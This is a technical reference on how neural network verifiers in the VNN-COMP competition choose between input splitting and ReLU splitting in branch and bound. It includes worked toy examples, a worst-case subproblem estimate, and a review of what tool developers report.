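# How competition neural network verifiers choose between input splitting and ReLU splitting

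## The two kinds of split and how the competition runs a verifier

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, and not only on the inputs that someone thought to test. A common requirement is that an image classifier keep its answer when each pixel changes by a small amount. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the problem in general form. Let φ be the set of allowed inputs, ψ the set of acceptable outputs and N the network. A verifier has to prove that

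for every x in φ, N(x) lies in ψ,

or else produce a counterexample, meaning an input in φ whose output falls outside ψ. The field borrows its vocabulary from satisfiability solving, and the terms read backwards at first. SAT means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds. A complete verifier always reaches one of the two answers if it has enough time.

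VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the latest round, that the best tools again compute bounds on the network's output and divide the problem whenever those bounds are too loose. A tool can divide a problem in two different ways, and this reference explains how the competing tools choose between them.

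### Bounds, and what happens when they are too loose

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce every property to a condition on a single output. To verify that a weighted sum of the outputs exceeds b, they append a final layer that computes the sum minus b. The property holds exactly when the minimum of this new output over the input region is positive, so any lower bound above zero proves it.

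Finding such a bound would be easy for a linear network, but most networks in the competition contain ReLUs, nonlinear units that take an incoming value z and output max(z, 0). Bound propagation handles them by computing guaranteed ranges for the network's values, one layer at a time.

The toy network that Bunel and colleagues use shows the method and its weakness. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−2, 2]. One ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ and outputs a; the other receives −x₁ − x₂ and outputs b. The network's output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove y > −5. Each ReLU's input lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −8, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true minimum is −4 because a and b can never both be positive, but interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds them separately.

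Both ReLUs in the toy network are unstable, meaning that the computed bounds allow the incoming value z to be negative or positive. Each ReLU may therefore be off (output 0) or on (output z). A stable ReLU is linear on the region and adds no looseness to the bounds. For an unstable ReLU with l ≤ z ≤ u, where l < 0 < u, many verifiers use linear bounds instead of intervals. The output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the toy network these constraints give a + b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −4, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the small gap between the bounds at each unstable ReLU carries into the next layer, and the final bound is often inconclusive.

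Branch and bound is the standard remedy. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the pattern behind most modern verifiers. The tool keeps a list of unsolved subproblems, starting with only the original problem. It takes one off the list, splits it, and bounds each part. Parts with a lower bound above zero need no further work, and parts with an inconclusive bound go back on the list. The search ends when the list is empty or the tool finds a real counterexample.

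### Cutting an input, or fixing a ReLU

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, name two main strategies for the splitting step. An input split takes one input xᵢ with range [lᵢ, uᵢ] and cuts the range, usually at the midpoint mᵢ = (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ mᵢ in one part, mᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ in the other.

A ReLU split takes one unstable ReLU and separates its two states:

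z ≥ 0 with output z in one part, z ≤ 0 with output 0 in the other.

Suppose a tool tries to verify the toy problem with input splits and plain intervals. Cutting x₁ at zero improves the bound from −8 to −6 in each half, which is still not enough. Cutting x₂ at zero in both halves leaves four boxes, each with an interval bound of −4, so three cuts prove the property. In two of the four boxes, both ReLUs are still unstable, with incoming values between −2 and 2. Input splitting can succeed without resolving every ReLU, as long as it shrinks the region until the bounds are tight enough to prove the property.

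ReLU splitting can do better here if the bounding method carries the new constraint from the split ReLU to the other one. Suppose the verifier splits the ReLU that receives x₁ + x₂. In the part where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the other ReLU receives a value of at most zero, so b = 0 and y ≥ −4. The same bound holds in the other part by symmetry, so one split is enough. Plain interval arithmetic cannot carry the constraint across, because x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 does not narrow the range of x₁ or x₂ alone, so its bound in that part stays at −8. Even after both ReLUs are split, its bound is still −8 in the case where both are on, although y is exactly 0 there. The benefit of a ReLU split therefore depends on the bounding method far more than the benefit of an input split does.

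Bunel and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A narrower input range lets the verifier recompute tighter bounds at every layer, whereas a ReLU split may not tighten the bounds in the layers before that ReLU. Input splits also never produce an empty subproblem, which ReLU splits can do when their decisions contradict each other. But they note that inputs make up a small share of the possible branching points in a large network, and that scoring each input before every split takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

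The number of cases from ReLU splits is finite but can be huge, since N ReLUs allow up to 2^N on/off patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025). A search seldom has to visit them all. In a worked example from Ugare and colleagues, a network with four ReLUs has 16 patterns, and the search finishes after four splits and nine bound computations.

### Which kind comes before which one

A verifier that has to split must first decide whether to cut an input or fix a ReLU, and then which input or ReLU to choose. The literature tends not to separate these two decisions. This reference is about the first.

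Most of the named heuristics choose which input or which ReLU to split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists the input heuristics under their own heading. The simplest splits the input with the widest remaining range. Another, BaBSB, comes from Bunel and colleagues. It tries a split on each input in turn, estimates the lower bound in both halves, and picks the input whose worse half has the highest estimated lower bound. Their BaBSR scores each unstable ReLU by a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Both heuristics use an estimate of how much a candidate split would improve the output bound, called a look-ahead score in this report, but neither compares an input with a ReLU.

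The choice of ReLU matters a great deal for speed, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses. That paper defines branch and bound as splitting on unstable ReLUs, and so does *Learning to Split*, where "prioritization of splits" means choosing the next ReLU. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool that won the 2026 competition, describes the search as splitting the input box. Each paper fixes the kind of split before discussing heuristics, so a sophisticated method for picking a neuron doesn't show that anyone had a method for deciding whether to split neurons at all.

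### What the competition asks of a tool

An instance in VNN-COMP is one network, one property and one timeout. A benchmark is a set of related instances, for example one image classifier with a hundred test images. Whoever proposes the benchmark sets the timeouts, which under the 2026 rules may total at most six hours per benchmark. Each team supplies a preparation script and an execution script, and the organisers run both on every instance, passing in the network file, the property file and the timeout. The tool's developers also provide its parameters, which allows per-benchmark tuning, where a tool's options are set separately for each benchmark before the scored run.

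A correct answer earns 10 points whether it is SAT or UNSAT. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout, an error or an "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then scale the totals so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100.

This scheme gives no bonus for speed, so an inefficient kind of split doesn't lower a team's score until it makes an instance time out. Every benchmark also has the same weight, whether it has 12 instances, like the control benchmark cersyve, or 1,080, like the text-classification benchmark safeNLP. A team that picks the wrong kind of split for one small benchmark can lose as much as it would on a very large one, so it has good reason to look at each benchmark individually.

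### Effective input dimension and ACAS Xu

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) states the usual view that ReLU splitting scales better to images than input splitting, because the number of subproblems produced by splitting the input space can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

What matters for input splitting is the effective input dimension, the number of inputs that can vary in a given problem. This can be far smaller than the number of inputs the network takes. VGGNet16, a large image classifier in the competition, takes 150,528 input values, and its properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The easiest of these problems has very few inputs to split, even though the network is the same.

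Ladner and colleagues give an effective input dimension for most of the 2026 benchmarks, but some of their figures appear to be the size of the network's input instead. For Collins RUL CNN, which predicts the remaining life of mechanical parts, they list 400 to 800, although the robustness properties perturb only 2 to 16 inputs, according to the benchmark's description. For a benchmark on distribution shift they list 792, although its properties hold the image fixed and vary only a small code that controls the distortion. A tool doesn't need the table, since it can count the inputs whose lower and upper bounds differ in the property file.

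The standard low-dimensional case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, one per advisory. It issues the advisory with the lowest output. One property that Brix and colleagues describe requires that neither "strong left" nor "strong right" have the lowest output when an intruder approaches head-on. The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days to solve and some did not finish.

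Input splitting is attractive for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs. Cutting each input into eight equal pieces gives 8^5 = 32,768 boxes, while the 300 ReLUs in each network allow up to 2^300 patterns, roughly 2 × 10^90. The α,β-CROWN tutorial describes processing tens of thousands of subdomains at once on a single graphics processor. For a small colour image with 3,072 varying values, cutting every input once would give 2^3072 boxes. A search need not visit every pattern or box, so these counts cannot settle the choice, but they explain the intuition that most developers start from.

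### Five types of selection rule, and a test for them

A selection rule is whatever determines that a verifier uses input splits, ReLU splits or both. The rules fall into five types.

- A fixed rule uses one kind of split always. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, splits only inputs.
- With a hand-set rule, developers write down the kind of split for each benchmark. Ugare and colleagues did much the same outside the competition when they used input splitting for ACAS Xu and ReLU splitting for image classifiers.
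- A threshold rule measures a feature of the problem and compares it with a cut-off. The obvious feature is effective input dimension. Another is the stability ratio, the share of ReLUs in a subproblem that the bounds already fix as on or off. PyRAT's developers describe a rule of roughly this type, with input splits for smaller problems and ReLU splits for larger networks.
- A score rule measures, on the instance itself, how well each kind of split works. It might compare the look-ahead score of the best input with that of the best ReLU.
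- A mixed rule makes both kinds of split in one search, as CORA does.

These categories overlap. If developers change a threshold from one benchmark to the next, the rule is hand-set in practice, however the code is written. A mixed rule also needs a way to set how many splits of each kind to make.

To judge these rules, the later sections apply a test that is this reference's own and comes from none of the sources. A selection rule is principled to the degree that it meets three conditions:

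1. The tool computes the choice from the instance.
2. The developers give a reason for the rule that refers to the cost of the search.
3. The rule works on benchmarks on which nobody adjusted it.

A rule can meet one condition and fail another. A fixed rule that performs well everywhere meets the third, but the tool computes nothing. A hand-set rule may have an excellent reason behind it and still offer no guidance on a new problem. A threshold on input dimension easily meets the first condition and needs only a sentence of explanation to meet the second, so whether it meets all three depends mostly on the third.

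The competition is a poor test of the third condition for such a threshold. Seven of the benchmarks in the 2026 table have at most six varying inputs, the image benchmarks have at least 784, and only a handful lie in between. A verifier would choose the same kind of split on most of these benchmarks with a cut-off of 10 or 20, so a good score is weak evidence that either number is right.

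## What worst-case analysis says the choice should depend on

Verifiers use a cut-off on effective input dimension because input splitting takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. But the amount of computation also depends on how tight the bounds have to be, and for ReLU splitting it depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. The estimate in this section combines all three quantities in one inequality. It is derived here from standard facts about ReLU bounds and does not appear in any of the sources.

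### How much error a single split removes

Take an unstable ReLU whose incoming value z lies between l and u. The upper limit u(z − l)/(u − l) is a straight line above the true output max(z, 0). The two are furthest apart at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line has already reached

gap = −lu/(u − l) ≤ (u − l)/4.

For a given width u − l, the gap is largest when l = −u. A ReLU with range −2 to 2 has a gap of 1, and one with range −1 to 3 has a gap of 3/4. Many verifiers replace the two lower limits with a single line αz and choose the slope α between 0 and 1. With α = u/(u − l), the error below the ReLU is no larger than the gap above it, so the limit of (u − l)/4 still holds.

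A ReLU split removes one neuron's gap completely, but the gaps at the other unstable ReLUs remain unless the new constraint narrows their ranges. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also states that a split removes the neuron's error completely, though it measures that error as an area instead of a height.

An input split shrinks many gaps slightly at once. In the first layer, the width of the range of a ReLU's incoming value is the sum, over the inputs, of each input's width times the absolute value of its weight. If d inputs contribute equally, halving one of them narrows the range by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and about 0.06% for 784. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) write in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* that as the number of inputs grows, cutting the range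 of only one becomes less likely to fix any ReLU, which they call the "curse of dimensionality". With few inputs, the choice of which one to split also matters less, and they report that simply cutting the widest input does reasonably well on ACAS Xu.

### Counting the subproblems

If every input has a range of width w, the ranges inside the network grow at most in proportion to w, and so do the gaps. The total error in the output bound is therefore at most cw, where the constant c depends on the network's weights and the bounding method. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU contributes the size of its output weight times the sum of the sizes of its input weights, and c is a quarter of the total. In a deep network c can be very large, because each layer can widen the ranges it receives.

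Suppose also that the property holds with margin m, meaning that the true minimum of the output is m above the threshold. A box of width w′ then has a bound at least m − cw′ above the threshold, so the verifier is done with it once cw′ ≤ m (counting a bound exactly at the threshold as a success). Each input therefore needs about cw/m pieces, and uniform cutting needs about

(cw/m)^d boxes.

With ReLU splits the count is simpler. If k ReLUs are unstable, fixing all of them takes at most 2^k final subproblems, or leaves, and the network is linear on each. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, point out that the bounds are exact at that stage only if the verifier also enforces every split constraint. Assuming that it does, input splitting has the smaller limit when

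d · log₂(cw/m) < k.

With five inputs and cw/m = 4, the limit for input splitting is 4^5 = 2^10 = 1,024 boxes, which equals the limit for ReLU splitting with ten unstable ReLUs. Input splitting therefore has the smaller limit if more than ten of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network are unstable. With 784 inputs, the size of a small greyscale digit image, the same ratio gives 4^784 = 2^1568 boxes, so ReLU splitting has the smaller limit unless more than 1,568 ReLUs are unstable.

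A cut-off on dimension would give the same answers in the examples so far, but dimension alone can mislead in both directions. If the five-input problem has a margin 256 times smaller, the ratio rises to 1,024 and the input limit to 2^50. ReLU splitting then has the lower limit for a network with 40 unstable ReLUs, despite its five inputs. A large image problem can go the other way if its bound only just fails, say with cw/m = 1.01. If all 784 inputs contribute equally to the error, each halving removes 1/1,568 of it, so halving 16 inputs is enough. That makes 65,536 boxes, and the two limits are equal at 16 unstable ReLUs instead of 1,568, though this second case is extreme.

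A tool can count d easily, and k after one pass of bound propagation. It can't get m in advance, because m is the answer to the minimisation problem it is trying to solve. The best it can do with little compute is run the network on some inputs. The lowest output it finds, measured from the threshold, is an upper bound on m.

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, note that a small allowed change to an image leaves most ReLUs fixed, while a large one makes counterexamples easy to find. The hardest problems lie in between, where many ReLUs are unstable. Widening the input region therefore raises w and k and lowers m at the same time, and it isn't obvious in advance which side of the inequality grows faster.

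### A network with two ReLUs

A small example shows how the margin can decide the matter. Let

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The task is to prove an upper limit f ≤ t, which is the same as proving that t − f is at least zero. The true maximum of f is 2, reached whenever x₁ = 1.

Each ReLU receives a value z between −2 and 2, so its upper line is 1 + z/2. Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and leaves f ≤ 2 + x₁ ≤ 3. This bound is 1 above the true maximum.

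Now cut x₁ at zero. In the half with x₁ ≥ 0, both incoming values lie between −1 and 2, each upper line becomes 2(z + 1)/3, and the sum is 4(x₁ + 1)/3, which is at most 8/3. The other half has a bound of 4/3. (Cutting x₂ is worse, since it leaves 8/3 in both halves.)

Compare a split on the first ReLU. If it is off, f is at most 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at most 2. If it is on, the bound is

(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2,

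which still equals 3 at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. Enforcing the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 doesn't help, because the corner satisfies it and the second ReLU can still receive anything from −2 to 2. The worst bound after the split is exactly what it was before.

One more split is enough to reach the exact bound of 2. Where the first ReLU is on, splitting the second gives f = 2x₁ if the second is on and f = x₁ + x₂ if it is off, and both are at most 2. The part where the first ReLU is off is the third leaf, and its bound is also exactly 2.

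Input splitting brings the bound close to 2 but never all the way. After repeated halving, the box next to x₁ = 1 has width h and bound 4(1 + h)/(2 + h), which is 2.4 for h = 1/2, 2.03 for h = 1/32, and above 2 for every positive h. Cutting x₂ as well doesn't help, because the second ReLU stays unstable in any box that contains the corner. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) accept this limitation in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, where their verifier splits only inputs. They say that input splitting is not complete for ReLU networks but tightens bounds rapidly when there are few inputs.

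The table gives the number of leaves for four versions of the claim. This network has two inputs and two unstable ReLUs, with c = 1 and w = 2.

| Claim | Margin m | Leaves, halving x₁ | Leaves, splitting ReLUs | Estimate (cw/m)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 2.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | about 8 |
| f ≤ 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| f ≤ 2.05 | 0.05 | 7 | 3 | 1,600 |
| f ≤ 2 | 0 | never finishes | 3 | no limit |

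The network, the input box, d and k are the same in every row. Input splitting is better in the first row and worse in the last two only because the margin shrinks. A rule based only on dimension, or only on dimension and the number of unstable ReLUs, would make the same choice in every row, so it would be wrong in either the first or the third.

### Why the limits say little about typical searches

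The table also shows that the estimate is pessimistic, since it allows 1,600 boxes for f ≤ 2.05 when seven are enough. Uniform cutting makes every box as small as the hardest part of the input region requires, whereas a real search makes narrow boxes only near x₁ = 1 and never cuts x₂. ReLUs also become stable as boxes shrink, which reduces the error further.

The ReLU limit is loose for other reasons. One is that most on/off patterns never occur when there are few inputs. Each first-layer ReLU switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and k such boundaries in d dimensions create at most

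C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,d) regions,

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. With the 50 ReLUs in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network and five inputs, the sum is 2,369,936, while 2^50 is about 10^15. Low dimension therefore helps ReLU splitting too, provided the verifier notices when its splits contradict each other. The usual argument for input splits on small problems counts the benefit of low dimension on one side only.

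A search also drops many subproblems before it has fixed every ReLU. In a toy network from *Learning to Split*, the off state of one ReLU rules out a counterexample, so that branch ends after a single split. Splitting a different ReLU first only reveals which of two inputs is larger, so the search has to continue. On the hard image problems that all of Lu and Kumar's methods solved, a search with a hand-designed ReLU score needed 2,494 branches on average, whereas a full tree on just 20 unstable ReLUs has over a million leaves.

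The choice should also depend on the bounding method, which the 2^k estimate leaves out. Ferrari and colleagues added constraints that tie several neurons together, which reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on two residual image networks. A tighter method also lowers c, and the input estimate falls by the same factor raised to the power d. A team that improves its bounds may therefore need to revisit its choice of split, even if its benchmarks stay the same.

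Both limits concern properties that hold. If a property fails, the search can stop at the first counterexample, so the order in which it visits subproblems may matter more than how it creates them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* changes only that order and keeps an existing ReLU splitting heuristic.

Comparing the two upper limits shows which kind of split has the better guarantee, but not which search is shorter on an average instance, because one limit may be a thousand times too high and the other nearly exact. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying what a rule should measure than for choosing the split.

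### Comparing the two kinds by estimated improvement

A score rule could avoid these formulas altogether by comparing look-ahead scores. Both kinds of split change the same output bound, so a common scale exists. Lu and Kumar define one. If a subproblem has a lower bound L < 0 and a split produces parts with bounds L₁ and L₂, the score is

[min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L] / (−2L).

A split scores 0 if neither part improves and 1 if it proves the property in both. The definition covers input nodes as well as ReLUs, and the method is claimed to work with a combination of the two, although the experiments split only ReLUs. A verifier can also bound both kinds of split in one search. CLIPPER, the verifier for control systems in *Closing the Loop*, stores an input box and a set of neuron constraints in every subproblem.

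There is good evidence for ranking splits by such scores when all the candidates are ReLUs. Strong branching tries every possible split and measures the immediate improvement from each before choosing one, which is usually too slow to be practical. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate it, and searches using the network needed about half as many branches as searches using the best hand-designed ReLU score.

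Comparing a ReLU with an input is harder, as the two-ReLU network shows. For the claim f ≤ 2, the starting bound on 2 − f is −1. Cutting x₁ produces parts with bounds of −2/3 and 2/3, for a score of 2/3. Splitting a ReLU produces −1 and 0, for a score of 1/2, so the rule picks the input split. It makes the same choice in every later box next to x₁ = 1 and never finishes. In each of these boxes, the ReLU split settles one part and leaves the other unchanged, which scores exactly 1/2, while cutting x₁ settles one part and slightly improves the other, which scores more. For f ≤ 2.05 the rule does finish, but with seven leaves instead of three.

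Changing how the score combines the two parts doesn't fix this. BaBSB ranks inputs by the worse part, and Bunel and colleagues mention the better part and the product as alternatives. All three favour cutting x₁ at the first split. The worse part's bound is 8/3 for x₁ and 3 for the other input, the better part's is 4/3 against 2, and the product of the two improvements is 5/9 against 0.

A ReLU split may improve the bound only after a second ReLU is fixed. When a score compares ReLUs with each other, this delay probably largely cancels out because all the candidates share it. It doesn't cancel out when the score compares a ReLU with an input. A fair score would have to use the bounds after more than one split. Two splits are enough here, since two cuts of x₁ leave a worst bound of 2.4 and two ReLU splits leave 2.

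The choice would also have to account for how much computation each subproblem takes. After an input split, the verifier only repeats its bound propagation on a smaller box. After a ReLU split, it also has to carry the new constraint through the network, which plain linear bound propagation can't do, as *Closing the Loop* notes. β-CROWN, one of the bounding methods in α,β-CROWN, handles the constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. If the split requires the ReLU's input z to be at least 0, subtracting βz from the output can't raise it. The minimum of the output minus βz over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the subproblem, and the verifier looks for the β that makes this bound highest. For example, if the output is simply z, with z between −4 and 4, then β = 0 gives a bound of −4 and β = 1 gives the exact answer, 0. Finding good multipliers takes repeated optimisation steps in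 each subproblem.

ReLU splits can save work too. Ferrari and colleagues' verifier, MN-BaB, keeps its bounds for every layer up to and including the one with the split ReLU, so a split late in the network leaves little to recompute. Neither kind of split always takes less computation, and comparing them by the number of subproblems is not enough when a subproblem of one kind takes several times as long as one of the other.

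MN-BaB's cost-adjusted branching is the closest published model for a fair comparison between input and ReLU splitting. It divides the expected improvement in the bound by the expected cost, which it approximates by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the next bounds. The MN-BaB paper notes that the true cost also includes all later subproblems, but reports that the immediate cost is a good substitute. The adjustment made verification about 50% faster on average. Out of 100 test images, it raised the number verified from 51 to 55 on one network and from 65 to 67 on another. MN-BaB never splits inputs, so it uses the adjustment only to choose between ReLUs.

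Hardware also affects the comparison. Wu and colleagues give the example of one split whose parts take 10 and 300 seconds and another whose parts take 150 and 160. Both splits take 310 seconds on one processor, but on two processors the second takes 160 seconds instead of 300. A score that ignores balance would not reflect this difference.

Looking more than one step ahead takes a lot of computation. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* tests two-step look-ahead for ReLU splits, and limits the computation by trying only 10 or 15 candidates and only near the top of the search. In the verifier Marabou, this cut the time on one hard instance from 538 seconds to 66, but raised it on an easy one from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, most of it spent on the look-ahead. Marabou solved 47 instances instead of 30 on one benchmark, but the number barely changed on several image networks. In α,β-CROWN,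 which already looked one step ahead, adding the second step solved at most one more instance per benchmark and cut the time by 15 to 24% on provable instances that needed branching. These modest gains come from choosing among ReLUs, where one step already does well, so they may understate how much a second step would help in choosing between input splits and ReLU splits.

A score that compares input splits with ReLU splits would have to reserve places on its shortlist for each kind. In the two-ReLU network, the right first split for f ≤ 2 ranks below the wrong one on every one-step measure above, so a shortlist based on those measures could discard it before the second step begins. On a problem with five varying inputs, reserving places takes little extra computation because trying all the inputs adds only five candidates.

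## What developers say about their choice in the competition reports

After each round of VNN-COMP, the organisers publish a report that includes a short description of every tool, written by the tool's own team. The reports from 2021 to 2026 contain 58 of these descriptions, covering 29 tools. They are mostly a paragraph or two long and mainly cover bounding methods, supported layer types and earlier publications. Only the teams behind OVAL, MN-BaB and PyRAT describe any way of choosing between input splits and ReLU splits, and none of them gives a numerical threshold for switching.

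Other tools may still make both kinds of split. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team mentions branching on both inputs and activations but doesn't say how the tool chooses between them. An omission is weak evidence about what a program does, especially in a description this short.

### OVAL, MN-BaB and PyRAT

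The earliest statement comes from the developers of OVAL, a verifier from the University of Oxford, in the report by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. OVAL splits ReLUs when the input dimension is medium to large. It chooses which ReLU to split using a method called FSB, which combines a quick score for each neuron with a fast approximation of strong branching. The developers write that OVAL "can revert to input splitting" for networks with few inputs.

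That wording doesn't make clear whether the program counts the inputs or a person sets an option. The developers are clearer about bounds, saying that OVAL chooses adaptively between a looser algorithm and a tighter one meant for harder properties. They evidently thought this automatic choice was worth mentioning, but they don't claim that OVAL also chooses the kind of split automatically.

The missing threshold can't have mattered much in 2021, when the benchmarks had either few inputs or many, as they did in 2026. Of the eight that OVAL entered, two had at most five inputs and six had at least 784, so any cut-off from 5 to 783 would have sorted them the same way.

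MN-BaB's developers are the most explicit about who chooses, stating that the tool's verification modes "were selected manually per benchmark/network type". *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces their list of modes. The standard mode uses branch and bound with linear bound propagation. Another splits the input region. A third encodes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. A commercial solver then branches on those variables, and so makes ReLU splits of its own.

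Adding an input-splitting mode for problems with few inputs is consistent with the argument of the MN-BaB paper, although the paper considered ReLU splits only. Ferrari and colleagues set input splitting aside because it is inefficient when there are many inputs. They cited Bunel and colleagues, who had introduced their ReLU strategy for convolutional networks with high-dimensional inputs, where earlier methods often failed. The competition also included smaller problems. Four of the 12 scored benchmarks in 2022 had at most 14 varying inputs, and MN-BaB entered every benchmark. In terms of the three conditions for a principled rule, the developers had a reason based on the amount of computation the search takes, but they applied it by hand.

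The manual choice also changed the bounding method. MN-BaB's input-splitting mode uses forward bound propagation, which works from the inputs towards the output. The method in the paper starts from the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. If the input-splitting mode did better on some benchmark, the competition result alone could not show whether the split or the bounding method was responsible.

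The same developers had put much more work into choosing among ReLUs. Besides the cost adjustment described earlier, they devised a score that ranks ReLUs by how strongly the active multi-neuron constraints on each one affect the final bound, but neither method compares a ReLU with an input.

PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), the only branching its developers mention is on inputs, for "smaller networks and problems", with heuristics such as ReCIPH. For larger networks they list computation on a graphics processor (GPU) and a local search for counterexamples. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), they also mention ReLU splits, which they assign to larger ReLU networks.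 The descriptions for 2025 and 2026 keep that division.

Unlike these descriptions, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains the division. According to the paper, branching on inputs works well in low dimension but becomes less efficient as the input space grows, so the developers added ReLU branching. They also argue that a ReLU usually depends on several inputs, so splitting it divides several input dimensions at once. A constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 does cut the input region diagonally, across both dimensions, but plain interval arithmetic could not use such a cut in the toy network.

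The PyRAT paper describes an input-splitting procedure that cuts the chosen input into k parts, where k is a setting. To choose the input, the tool estimates each one's importance from the width of its range and from how the input relates to the output in the computed bounds. PyRAT therefore computes which input to cut for each instance, but it is less clear that it computes whether to cut inputs at all. From 2023 to 2025, the developers wrote that different verification modes "can be selected" depending on the benchmark, without saying who or what selects them. The sentence is missing in 2026, which could reflect a change in the tool or just a shorter text.

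The descriptions of PyRAT may also differ from what ran in the competition. From 2023 to 2025, its developers wrote that it uses GPU computation on larger networks, and in 2024 and 2025 they tied its ReLU splitting to "fast GPU computation". But the reports' tables list PyRAT on a machine without a GPU in all three years, and it moved to a GPU machine in 2026. The simplest explanation is that the developers were describing what PyRAT can do in general. If so, their account of its splitting may also describe what it can do, and the scored run could have used different settings.

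### Tools set up for each benchmark

The developers of NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, wrote in Brix and colleagues' 2023 report that they used the same approach for all properties, with "no fine-tuning for individual benchmarks". In 2024 they wrote instead that they tailor the solver approach to each benchmark. They don't say why, but NNV entered nearly the whole regular track that year, up from six benchmarks, so it had more kinds of network to handle. The statement about tailoring appears again in 2025 and 2026, each time with the words "updated from last year's", which suggests that the team carried the paragraph over.

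NNV's developers tailor the method for computing the reachable set, the set of outputs the network can produce. NNV first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a rough approximation of the reachable set, then a less conservative one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. The developers may start NNV at a later stage, depending on the size of the network and the input.

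The description doesn't mention input splits or ReLU splits, but the exact stage implies ReLU splits. NNV represents sets of values as star sets, which are convex. If a set contains both negative and positive values of z, applying the ReLU usually makes it non-convex, so an exact analysis has to cut the set at z = 0 and follow the two pieces separately. Choosing how early to start the exact analysis is therefore also a choice of how early to split ReLUs, but nothing in the description suggests that the team weighs this against splitting inputs.

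ERAN, an earlier verifier by some of MN-BaB's developers, also had fixed settings for each benchmark. It combined bounds on groups of neurons with a partial MILP encoding, in which only some ReLUs get a 0/1 variable. Its developers don't name a kind of split, although the solver would have branched on those variables. They acknowledge that because ERAN used the same abstractions, or approximations, for every instance in a benchmark, it could fail on a property that a slower abstraction would have verified within the time limit. The same problem can arise when the kind of split is set once for a whole benchmark.

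Only VERAPAK's team gives numbers for its manual settings. The tool works only on the input region, where it tests representative points, checks the region as a whole and partitions it if the check is inconclusive. In 2022 its developers set the granularity to 1/256 for networks they "deemed to be image-based" classifiers and to a thousandth of each input's range for all others. This manual setting controls how finely VERAPAK searches the input region, not whether it splits inputs or ReLUs.

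### Tools with one kind of split

PeregriNN's developers mention only ReLU splits. At each step the tool solves a linear program and uses the solution to decide which ReLU to fix. NeVer2, a 2024 entrant, branches on unstable ReLUs, preferring those in early layers or those whose linear bounds enclose the largest area. Both tools ran on benchmarks with very few inputs, where the usual advice is to split inputs. PeregriNN ran on networks with two inputs as well as on colour images, and NeVer2 ran on the same two-input benchmark and on ACAS Xu. The descriptions don't show whether the teams disagreed with the usual advice or just hadn't implemented input splitting.

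Agate, by contrast, always splits inputs, and it computes bounds with interval arithmetic. It entered image benchmarks as well as small control problems. According to its developer in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the only tuning for particular benchmarks was a smaller batch size for large models. Such limited tuning should make it easier to judge input splitting on its own, but a late bug produced invalid counterexamples, and the tool was an early version with basic bounds. A low score is therefore weak evidence against its splitting rule.

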